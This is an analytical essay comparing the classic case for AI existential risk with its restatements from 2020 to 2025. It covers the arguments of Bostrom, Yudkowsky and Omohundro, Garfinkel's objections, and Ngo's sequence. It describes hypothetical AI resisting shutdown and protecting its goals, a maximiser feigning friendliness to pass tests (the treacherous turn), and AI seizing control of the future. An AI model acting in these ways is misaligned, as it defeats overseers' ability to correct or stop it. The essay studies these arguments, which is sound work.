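# Restatements of the AI risk case, 2020 to 2025, compared with the earlier case

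## What was the case for AI risk before 2020, and why was it restated?

The case for existential risk from artificial intelligence is that AI systems more capable than people could permanently end human control of the future, and might kill everyone. Its early authors wrote most of it between 2000 and 2014, and four later texts set out the whole case again. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published the essay sequence "AGI safety from first principles" in 2020 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2022, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies".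 All four reach much the same conclusion as the older texts, but with somewhat different arguments. Some readers see the differences as ordinary tidying, while others suspect that the reasons changed and the conclusion did not. That worry is also behind Tom Adamczewski's 2019 analysis of shifting arguments and a continuing dispute over what MIRI once said about human values.

### The earlier case in six premises

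Most of the earlier case comes from four authors. The British mathematician I. J. Good began it in 1965 with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The AI researcher Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* in 2007 and presented it at a conference in March 2008. Yudkowsky drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in 2006 for an academic volume that appeared in 2008. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title is his term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The case can be put as the following numbered premises.

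1. A machine better than people at designing AI would design better machines still, so AI could go from human ability to far beyond it in a short time (the intelligence explosion, or fast takeoff).
2. The first system to make that passage could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world (decisive strategic advantage).
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (orthogonality).
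4. Agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence).
5. Nobody knows how to supply a machine with an objective that matches what humans value, and an objective that comes close may still be disastrous (value specification).
6. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well while it was weak, so tests would not expose the error (the treacherous turn).

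These premises imply that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, meaning the outcome to expect unless a special effort to prevent it succeeds.

Only Bostrom's book has all six, but Yudkowsky used his own numbered list in an exchange that the economist Caplan (2016) published. The list began with orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky asked Caplan which statements he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest of the orthogonality item "sufficiently jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed with it, a complaint about vocabulary that came up again later.

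### Takeoff and the lead it would give

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Burden (2023) reprints in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In that passage, he mentioned the danger only in this proviso. He was keen to see the machine built, and thought human survival depended on building it early.

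Yudkowsky's chapter introduces the problem of speed. His main analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron set off. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the pile behaved quite differently once *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement in AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement triggers *k* more on average, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. A tiny change in the quality of the system could therefore determine whether improvement stalls or explodes. The total is about 1,700 when *k* is 0.9994, but it grows without limit when *k* is 1.0006.

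The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish the value of *k* for AI research or show that *k* would hold steady as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky also cited human evolution. Humans have about three times the brain of chimpanzees and six times the prefrontal cortex, and that modest difference took the species, as he put it, from caves to skyscrapers. He judged sharp jumps likely. He also gave a prudential reason for assuming them, which a reader can accept without believing the forecast. A safety plan that works for a sudden jump should still work for slow progress, while a plan designed for slow progress may fail completely if a jump comes.

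Bostrom discussed this phase under the name takeoff, and called it fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or longer. He expressed the pace as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the fraction, is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, the bottom, is how hard the system is to improve further. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past some point the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows with the system's own intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. The disagreement over takeoff is largely about recalcitrance, which nobody knows how to measure.

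A fast takeoff matters because it could put one project far ahead of its rivals. If a project goes from human level to superintelligence in a few days, a rival six months behind has no time to respond. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and he argued that its holder could form a "singleton", a world order with a single effective agency at the top. Yudkowsky had earlier written of a first-mover effect, and argued that slow human hands would put no firm limit on what a fast mind could do. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would get through a subjective year every 31 seconds. In his example, such a mind might work out how to design proteins, order the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and have its own molecular machinery about a week later. Yudkowsky said that he was imagining this, and that a real superintelligence might find a better way.

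### Goals, means and the off switch

None of this is dangerous unless the system uses its power badly. Yudkowsky used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for arguments that skip this step, such as concluding that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The earlier case therefore needs to explain why a system would use its power badly, and orthogonality is the first half of that explanation.

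Bostrom's standard example is a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system can have any amount of it and still apply it to making paperclips. This is his answer to the common objection that anything so clever would realise that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. Yudkowsky made the same point by describing a map of possible minds on which all of humanity fills one tiny circle, so that human experience of other humans is a poor guide to the rest. Both are claims about what is possible. They show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but not which goals engineers will in fact produce.

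Instrumental convergence is the other half of the case, and Omohundro worked it out in most detail. In a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asked his audience to consider a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and a robot that has been switched off wins no more games. Suppose it would win a million more games if left running. Lowering the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point would then add ten thousand expected wins, so a good planner would give up many games to do it. The robot would therefore try to avoid shutdown even if no one had programmed it to. For similar reasons, it would benefit from copying itself to other machines and taking resources that belong to others, since more computing power means better chess.

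Omohundro also argued that such systems would protect their goals. A chess robot that let someone rewrite it to play checkers would win fewer games of chess, so the rewrite is a loss by its present goal. Yudkowsky made the same point by saying he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently does not want people to die.

For the general case, Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to drive in circles. He thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws and end up maximising an explicit utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. This part is weaker than the chess example. The theorem constrains the consistency of preferences,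 not their content, so an agent that ranks being switched off above everything else is still consistent. A system resists shutdown because it has a goal that it can only serve by continuing to run. Burden adds that humans, the most general intelligence known, do not obviously maximise any utility function, so general intelligence does not seem to require it.

Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he listed a few unusual cases in which a system would have reason to change its own utility function. Counteracting the drives has proved difficult. Burden describes a later analysis by Soares and colleagues of a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine's score for being shut down is too low, it resists shutdown. If the score is too high, it tries to get its overseers to press the button. If the designers tune the score so that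 the machine is indifferent, it has a reason to gamble and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

Bostrom adopted the list of drives and called it instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky had already written the best-known summary of the idea: the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

### Writing down the right goal, and testing it

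The obvious remedy, giving the machine a good goal, is hard to carry out. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned decades before, in a line that Scientific American reprinted, that people must make certain that the purpose they give a machine is the one "which we really desire". Bostrom calls this failure perverse instantiation, in which a system fulfils its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Burden recounts how hard it is to fix. Suppose the designers replace "as many paperclips as possible" with "exactly one million, then stop". The machine makes a million, but it can never be fully certain of its count. Another count would always make it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

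Examples of this kind assume that the machine receives its goal as a sentence and reads it too literally. Yudkowsky's chapter also has an example about training. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that designers then fix the result as the machines' basic values. Yudkowsky replied that many different rules can fit the same training data. He retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about an army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A system trained on smiles might likewise do well while pleasing people was the only way to produce smiles, but once it had the power, it might fill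 the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. To the objection that the AI would know its makers had not meant this, Yudkowsky replied that nobody hands the code to the AI for review: "The code is the AI." Hibbard answered that the tank analogy does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards.

On this view, giving an AI almost the right values could turn out as badly as giving it very wrong ones. The 2025 book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, still uses an illustration from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, in which a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty steers the world into one "best" day, repeated forever. The supplement describes that exact outcome as implausible but uses it to show how much one missing value could matter.

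The treacherous turn is Bostrom's reason for thinking that tests could mislead evaluators about whether a system has the wrong goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is kept in a sealed laboratory, and its overseers will release it if it seems friendly and erase it if it does not. It would act friendly because doing so produces more paperclips in the long run. A friendly system would behave in the same way, so the overseers would learn nothing from watching. Once the maximiser was too strong for anyone to stop, its behaviour would change. The smiley-face machine also passes its tests and fails later, but it conceals nothing. It fails because its learned rule picks out something different when its circumstances change. Evaluators might catch that kind of failure by testing in more varied situations, but a system that can tell it is being evaluated is a harder problem.

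### How Bostrom gets to catastrophe as the default

Bostrom combines these arguments in a chapter that asks whether the default outcome is doom. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and so be able to shape the future of Earth-originating life. Orthogonality means that nobody can assume it will care about human welfare. Instrumental convergence means that even a goal unrelated to people gives it reasons to gather resources without limit and to remove whatever might interfere. Humans are made of matter it could use, depend on more of that matter to live, and might try to switch it off. Human extinction is a likely result. Bostrom answers the objection that designers will choose a good goal with the difficulty of specifying values, and the objection that they will notice a bad one with the treacherous turn.

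Careful readers have disagreed about how strong Bostrom's conclusion is. According to the philosopher Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself a "serious possibility". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* attributes a stronger claim to Bostrom, that the superintelligence "would be likely" to capture most of the resources in the accessible universe and would likely put them to uses at odds with human values. The difference matters because orthogonality is only the claim that harmful goals are possible, and instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals would be harmful if a powerful agent pursued them without restraint. To conclude that harm is *likely*, one also needs to know something about how a real system acquires its goals, and the earlier case relies almost entirely on value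 specification for this.

### What the authors assumed about how AI would be built

So it matters how these authors expected people to build AI, and they did not agree. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that now looks accurate. Omohundro said his argument applied to any sufficiently powerful system, including neural networks and theorem provers. Yet the machine he described studies its own design, edits its own code and stores its goal as an explicit function, which is much easier to picture in a hand-written program than in a network of learned numbers.

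Yudkowsky compared early enthusiasm for neural networks to alchemy. He wanted designers to understand their system well enough to prove things about it, much as engineers verify a computer chip. His institute, then called the Singularity Institute, suspected, in a short statement of its views, that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that faster hardware alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky also warned that people might build AI by accumulating working algorithms that no one deeply understood, and he observed that better hardware reduces how much understanding a builder needs. He regarded this as a route to disaster and worked instead on AI that its designers would understand.

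The field took roughly the path he had warned about. From 2012, as Burden recounts, researchers found that they could scale up neural networks, a decades-old idea, and used them to recognise images, play Atari games and beat a world champion at Go. The computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until around 2010, every 5.7 months from then until about 2015, and roughly every ten months after that. By 2020 a single language model, trained to predict the next word of a text, could do sums, write essays and summarise documents. Engineers adjusted such systems by training and did not write a goal into their code. *Superintelligence* came out two years into this change and contains little about it.

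### Garfinkel's criticism

In July 2020, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), a long interview with a researcher at Bostrom's own institute. *Superintelligence* had brought Garfinkel into the field, and he wanted work on AI safety to expand, but it bothered him that so much rested on so little writing. Donors had committed millions of dollars and people had changed careers, yet almost the only detailed sources were Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and some MIRI papers. Newer arguments, some of which he found more plausible, often consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. Many machine learning researchers immediately disliked the arguments for AI risk, but few had written down what they thought was wrong with them.

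Some of Garfinkel's complaints were about presentation. The classic texts rely on abstractions such as "goals", "general intelligence" and "optimisation power", and it is hard to say what these correspond to in a machine learning system. They also rely on toy examples. People worried about pandemics or climate change can describe realistic disasters, but even defenders of the paperclip machine admit that it is unrealistic, and Garfinkel could not see what it was meant to represent. If engineers trained a system to follow spoken requests by rewarding responses that people liked, they would be rewarding common sense, so it would be strange to end up with a machine that took every request literally, with deadly results. As he remembered it, Bostrom's chapter on giving AI systems goals spends about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning.

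Garfinkel's more substantial objections were to the premises. The first was to what he called, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, the "brain in a box". In the classic story, AI has not changed the world much when, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued at length about the leap from there to superintelligence, but Garfinkel could find almost nothing in print defending the sudden arrival itself. He thought it more likely that AI would take over one task after another and that individual systems would slowly become more general. The first system to match humans at everything would then emerge among many others that already surpassed humans at most things. He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change would at some point become radically faster. If it did, he put the chance of that shift happening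 within two years at under 5%, though he admitted that he did not know where his numbers came from.

Garfinkel also doubted that making a system capable and giving it the right goal are separate jobs. If engineers train a house-cleaning robot in simulation and reward it for removing dust, it will rip open the cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would sell such a robot, so the engineers have to find a better way of conveying what they want before they have a useful product. In the classic picture, capability advances faster than work on goals, and safety researchers must solve the goal problem before a deadline. If Garfinkel is right, slow progress on goals also delays useful systems, which makes the problem somewhat less urgent. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker for tasks like city planning, where bad results are hard to see and methods might be good enough to deploy but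 not good enough to be safe.

Garfinkel questioned the instrumental convergence argument's inference from what is true of most possible designs to what is probable. Most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has them all shut, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut. The likely outcome depends on the process that selects the design. Engineers look at what they have made and correct it, and small adjustments to a neural network usually produce small changes in behaviour. A counterargument, then quite new in print, was that training itself may instil goals other than the intended one and that the system may hide them. Garfinkel said he did not yet understand that argument well. His provisional answer was that weaker systems would make clumsy attempts at deception first, and people would notice.

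That answer, like much of his case, depends on progress being gradual. He acknowledged that the more sudden the jump, the less time there is to catch an early failure and the weaker his reassurances become. A convincing argument for fast takeoff would therefore damage several of his objections at once, so together they count for less than their number suggests. But no one had published such an argument in the detail he was asking for. As Lempel and colleagues record, he was in an uncomfortable position because he mostly disagreed with the arguments that had been worked out fully, and no one had yet worked out the ones he found more sympathetic. In the interview he recommended a blog post by Ngo that sorted the competing arguments into types. Ngo began publishing his own full version of the case that September.

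## How can a refinement of an argument be told from a rewriting?

About five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, members of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place, discussed an essay by Philip Trammell on the epistemology of the subject. Trammell worried about a selection effect, in which people who find the first round of arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading, so most of those who know the arguments well will believe them, whether or not they are good. One commenter had a different reason for doubt, which was that the arguments had changed since Bostrom's book. If the old arguments were sound, the commenter would have expected researchers to refine them, and thought that some of the new arguments were too new to count as refinements.

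A defender replied that describing a problem Bostrom left out is not evidence against what he included. Someone else suggested that new people had joined the field and written about what interested them, and that few people had changed their minds. The critic answered that the newcomers would have used the old arguments if they had found them convincing.

The two sides then turned to particular cases. Both accepted the idea of inner misalignment, in which a trained system's own goals differ from the objective it was trained on, but they classified it differently. The critic called it a refinement, because it splits the old problem of matching an AI's values to human ones into two levels. The defender called it a separate problem, because either level can fail on its own. The critic's example of a real departure was "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.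 One of its scenarios has AI systems that seek influence, much as Bostrom's do. In the other, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and slowly lose control. The critic doubted that Bostrom had in mind anything like this second scenario, since no machine seizes power in it.

They also disagreed about whether *Superintelligence* relies on a sudden jump in capability. Both were working from memory, and one had listened to the audiobook some time before.

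A refinement keeps an argument's main premises and conclusion and makes them clearer, more modest or better supported, whereas a rewriting replaces a premise the argument depended on and presents the result as the same argument. A new argument is not evidence against an old one, because one conclusion can have several sound arguments. It is more worrying if people stop relying on a premise because they have come to doubt it, yet hold the conclusion as firmly as before.

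### Rescuing a theory

Philosophers of science have a sharper version of this problem, because defenders can save any theory from any observation by changing something else. Karl Popper proposed in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that defenders may add an assumption only if the enlarged theory rules out more than the old one did, and so can be refuted in more ways. One of his examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century saw Uranus straying from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated the planet's position, and found it in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries but did not say which actions were responsible or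 what to expect next. Their revision was ad hoc, meaning that it saved the conclusion but had no independent support or new testable consequence.

Popper's rule about definitions is at least as useful here. Scientists may redefine a term, but they must then examine the whole system again as if it were new, and he forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage". Suppose a later writer calls a takeoff of three years fast, where Bostrom meant minutes to days. The sentence "takeoff will be fast" has not changed, but a rival project six months behind the leader would now have time to respond. The claim that a fast takeoff would give the leader a large enough lead to dominate the world would therefore need a new argument.

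Imre Lakatos judged a series of theories instead of a single one. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) called a series progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. He expected scientists to protect a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it, and he accepted this as long as the adjustments led to discoveries. He also called a change "ad hoc" if it belonged to a patchwork of repairs with no unifying idea, even if it correctly predicted something new, which is a fault that Popper's rule does not cover.

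In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos said that a young research programme may need decades before it predicts anything, and that scientists can honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round. But honesty does require them to keep the record public. A rewriting breaks that requirement because readers can't see that a premise has been removed.

Lakatos's verdicts could also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he helped a colleague argue in 1974 that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ formed a degenerating programme. In 1987, James Flynn showed that people scored far higher than their parents or grandparents, a difference that heredity could not explain. Calling the case for AI risk degenerating likewise describes its present condition, and the case may recover.

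### Where an argument differs from a theory

These tests fit the case for AI risk badly in some respects. Its main prediction is a catastrophe that everyone hopes to prevent, and observing it would come too late for the test to be useful. That leaves the premises, and only some of them can be tested. Orthogonality, for example, is a claim about what is possible, which no finite search can refute. Popper allowed that untestable ideas can be useful and can become testable later, as the Copernican system did.

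Popper's rule can also penalise a real improvement. Suppose an author used to argue that AI will make a sudden jump and that the jump will lead to catastrophe, and now argues that catastrophe will follow with or without a jump. The new position is compatible with gradual progress, so it rules out less and is a step backwards by Popper's standard. It may still be a better argument, because it no longer depends on a doubtful forecast, but only if the author has shown that catastrophe would follow without the jump.

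Lakatos's work on mathematics is a closer match. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* follows a class's attempts to prove that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Sometimes a student finds a counterexample to a premise but not to the conclusion. The class can then improve the proof by replacing that premise with one that avoids the counterexample and still supports the conclusion, so replacing a premise is not a fault in itself.

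Other counterexamples contradict the conclusion too. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The class can restrict the claim to solids without holes, but each such restriction makes the claim cover less, and repeated restriction could eventually leave only the empty statement that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds. The case for AI risk could become empty in the same way. If an author answered every objection about human defences by defining a superintelligence as a system that can defeat all such defences, it would be true by definition that no defence could stop one. The open question would then be whether anyone will build one.

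Lakatos also applied the word "degenerating" to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to measure how far evidence supports a theory, a philosophical programme that made no empirical predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that Carnap kept solving problems, but that more and more of them had been created by his own earlier solutions. One can likewise ask whether a restatement answers questions that outsiders had raised or mostly repairs difficulties in the previous version.

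### Histories that hide a change

In "The Invisibility of Revolutions", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists rewrite their textbooks after each revolution and present earlier work as a series of steps towards the current view. A whole field can therefore lose sight of its own changes of mind. One of his examples is Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the proportion, but he had hardly mentioned forces and had not asked the question that Newton credited him with answering. Lakatos, who disagreed with Kuhn about much else, complained of similar histories. According to one popular account, when energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, a form of radioactivity, physicists settled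 on a new particle "after only the briefest vacillation". In fact, there were many more than two options, and physicists were still arguing in 1936.

Kuhn was writing about mature sciences, whose students learn from textbooks and rarely read the originals. AI risk has no agreed textbook, and most of its early texts are still online, so anyone can check a claim of continuity. Kuhn also thought that textbook writers make the history look more continuous than it was in order to teach the present theory, not to deceive. A restatement with this kind of history is a reason to check the older text, but only weak evidence of bad faith.

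In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, warned of a related mistake, in which historians who already have a later doctrine in mind find it in any earlier writer who said something similar. For example, scholars had debated whether Marsilius of Padua, in the fourteenth century, believed in the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after he died. Skinner also objected to the assumption that everything an author wrote must add up to one consistent system. Both warnings apply to the earlier case. Yudkowsky's story of the tank-spotting network that learned the wrong rule doesn't show that he already had a theory of trained systems with goals of their own, even though someone who knows about inner misalignment may recognise it in the story.

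Most of the writers Skinner studied were long dead, while most people who made the AI risk case are alive and can be asked what they meant. Their answers are of limited help, because what someone remembers in 2025 about an essay they wrote in 2006 is also a later reading of it. Skinner also wanted to know what a writer meant, whereas someone deciding how much to worry about AI mainly wants the best version of the argument. In Lakatos's dialogue, the characters likewise argue as mathematicians ought to have argued, while the footnotes record what happened. Either kind of reading is legitimate if readers are told which one they are getting.

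### Comparing two versions

The comparison has to begin with particular texts and dates, including the dates of criticisms. The blog post *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) is, by its own account, largely a reaction to an imperfectly digested worldview from 2016 to 2019, "which nobody might hold now". Lempel and colleagues published their interview with Garfinkel before any of the four restatements appeared, so his objections are to the earlier case. A reader has to check premise by premise whether they also apply to the later texts.

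The conclusion's scope and confidence also need to be compared. An argument strong enough to show that "AI could end human control of the future" may be far too weak to show that "AI will kill everyone." Confidence can vary even when the topic stays the same. The 2023 post still treats existential risk from AI as important, but criticizes people who treat catastrophe as all but assured. Weakening a premise and lowering the conclusion to match is ordinary refinement. If only the premise becomes weaker, the argument needs other support for its conclusion.

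The premises come after that, and each change brings its own obligation.

| Mark | What the author has done | What the author must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Made the same claim, perhaps in new words | That the words still mean the same thing |
| Weakened | Claimed less | That the conclusion still follows |
| Strengthened | Claimed more | Evidence for the extra part |
| Replaced | Given the old premise's job to a different claim | Support for the new claim, and an open statement that the old one has gone |
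| Dropped | Left the job undone | That the argument never needed the premise, or a less confident conclusion |
| Added | Introduced a further claim | Whether it is one more condition for catastrophe or a separate route to it |

Adding a premise can strengthen or weaken the case for AI risk. Catastrophe is less likely if the premise adds another thing that must go wrong, and more likely if it adds another independent way for things to go wrong.

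Calling part of an argument "dropped" also requires care, because researchers can stop working on a problem and still believe it is real. The critic on LessWrong cited the shrinking number of researchers who studied how an AI might safely rewrite itself. Another commenter answered that people leave a problem for many reasons, such as a lack of progress or pressure from funders for tangible results.

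A premise is essential if the conclusion, at its stated confidence, no longer follows without it. Replacing an essential premise without saying so is rewriting, whereas an author who announces the replacement has offered a new argument. A change involving an essential premise should have support apart from its usefulness in saving the conclusion, and consequences that someone could check, preferably in existing systems. If it has neither, it is ad hoc. Rewriting is a different fault from ad hoc revision, because an unannounced replacement may have excellent evidence behind it and improve the argument, even though it misleads readers about the argument's history.

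Some differences come from the audience. A book for the general public will leave out steps that a report for philosophers spells out, but this does not mean the author has retracted them. The best check is to compare the book with what the same author wrote for specialists at about the same time. If the shorter version needs a premise that the author rejects elsewhere, simplification does not explain the contradiction.

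A field's arguments can also change without any of its members changing position. One commenter in Garfinkel's online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, had been pessimistic about AI for some time, for reasons the classic arguments did not fully capture, and had posted criticisms of those arguments on LessWrong. If such people later publish their own reasons, the field's arguments will change in this way. The field also had optimists who doubted the old arguments. One of them, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, summarised conversations with four researchers, including himself, who were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk" and thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely. The charge of keeping a conclusion but swapping the reasons can therefore only be made against a particular person or organisation, by comparing two of their texts. Likewise, one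 author's consistency over twenty years is not evidence of whether colleagues have been consistent.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers here are invented, and nobody in the debate has proposed them. Suppose an author gives a sudden jump in AI capability a probability of 0.5. Catastrophe has a probability of 0.8 if the jump happens and 0.2 if it does not. The total is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

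Some years later the author has come to doubt the jump, and gives it only 0.1. If nothing else changes, the total falls by almost half:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Yet the new text still puts the risk at 0.5. Even if a jump meant certain catastrophe, the total would be only 0.28. The gradual case now has nearly all the probability, so to reach 0.5, the probability of catastrophe in that case has to rise from 0.2 to about 0.47. The author needs to justify that rise, and might have a good argument for it, such as a newly discovered way for gradual progress to go wrong.

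If the author always thought gradual progress was that dangerous, the original calculation should have used 0.47 instead of 0.2, which would have made the total about 0.63. The author then either understated the risk at first or should have become less worried since.

The steps of a real argument may not be independent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of risk, which treat survival as a matter of separate layers of protection. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears. In the invented example, too, the numbers might not move separately. Evidence that progress will be gradual could also be evidence that people will have time to correct mistakes, in which case the 0.2 should fall along with the 0.5. Rough numbers are enough to identify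 the step that needs a new argument, but the arithmetic cannot establish how large the risk is.

### Where "canon" fits

Whether a text refines or rewrites an earlier argument depends on how their contents compare, while whether it is canonical depends on how people use it. A text belongs to a canon if a community treats it as the standard statement of its view, as shown by reading lists, citations and the versions that critics choose to answer. None of this shows whether the premises have changed. The textbooks Kuhn described were canonical and rewrote the past, while a scrupulous refinement may go unread. But canonical status does make a replaced premise harder to notice, because fewer newcomers go back to the older texts once they have learned the case from a canonical restatement.

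## What did Richard Ngo's 2020 sequence change?

Ngo began *AGI safety from first principles* as a summary of other people's arguments. By the time he posted it in September 2020, at about 15,000 words, it had become "more representative of my own views and less representative of anyone else's". He thought early work fitted modern machine learning poorly and recent work was scattered and brief, much as Garfinkel had complained that July. Ngo therefore decided to take no earlier claim for granted, though he ended up keeping several.

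He started from what he called the "second species" argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. If people build AIs that are better at these things and do not want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Ngo found this version too vague, and broke it into four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that:

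1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people would not want and conflict with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo concluded that there was "a significant chance" of humanity losing control of the future, which is a more modest claim than the earlier one that catastrophe is the default outcome. Losing control also need not mean extinction. Ngo's argument has an extra condition as well, the claim about agency. Bostrom mostly assumed that a superintelligence would have goals and pursue them, but Ngo thought this needed an argument.

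### Intelligence as generalisation

Ngo adopted the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and asked how a system could acquire it. Engineers can train the system on each task separately, much as they had to work out separately how to use electricity for each job. Or the system can learn skills on some tasks and apply them to others. For example, the language model GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it achieved record results on several other language tasks.

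Ngo thought the task-by-task approach could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but he doubted it could produce a good chief executive. Nobody can simulate everything that bears on running a company, and there are far too few executives to learn from, given that reinforcement learning can take billions of steps on much simpler tasks. An AI executive would have to reuse skills learned elsewhere, as human executives do. This reuse of skills gives "general intelligence", one of the abstractions Garfinkel had complained about, a meaning that researchers can test, though it still falls well short of a theory. In Filan's 2022 interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept" and compared it to energy at the start of the industrial revolution, when people used it on a huge scale without a precise idea of what it was.

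The sequence calls an AI superintelligent if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. Ngo saw no reason in principle why people could not build one. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and an artificial network could be far larger than a brain. Training a system also costs much more than running it, so whoever trains one AGI can afford to run many copies, which could divide up hard problems and learn from one another. Ngo expected superintelligence to take the form of such a group.

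He also changed the account of self-improvement. Omohundro had imagined a machine that edits its own code, but Ngo thought that a neural network adjusting its own weights would be like a person trying to become cleverer through brain surgery. An AGI would more plausibly design a better training method and train a successor, and a shortage of computing power could slow it down. To be sure that the successor shared its goals, it would also have to solve much the same problem that safety researchers are working on. Ngo found this mildly reassuring, since people might solve the problem first. One commenter objected that an AI's wanting a solution does not make it easier for people to find one. That is true, but Ngo's argument only requires the AI to wait until it has a solution. Another comment raised a stronger objection, that an AGI might see no need to check its successor's goals and so would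 have no reason to wait.

Ngo listed the emphasis on many interacting AIs as one of the new points. By 2022 he thought it mattered less for alignment than for how AGI would spread through the world. As he told Filan, copies of the first system will be aligned if and only if the original is.

### Agency without a utility function

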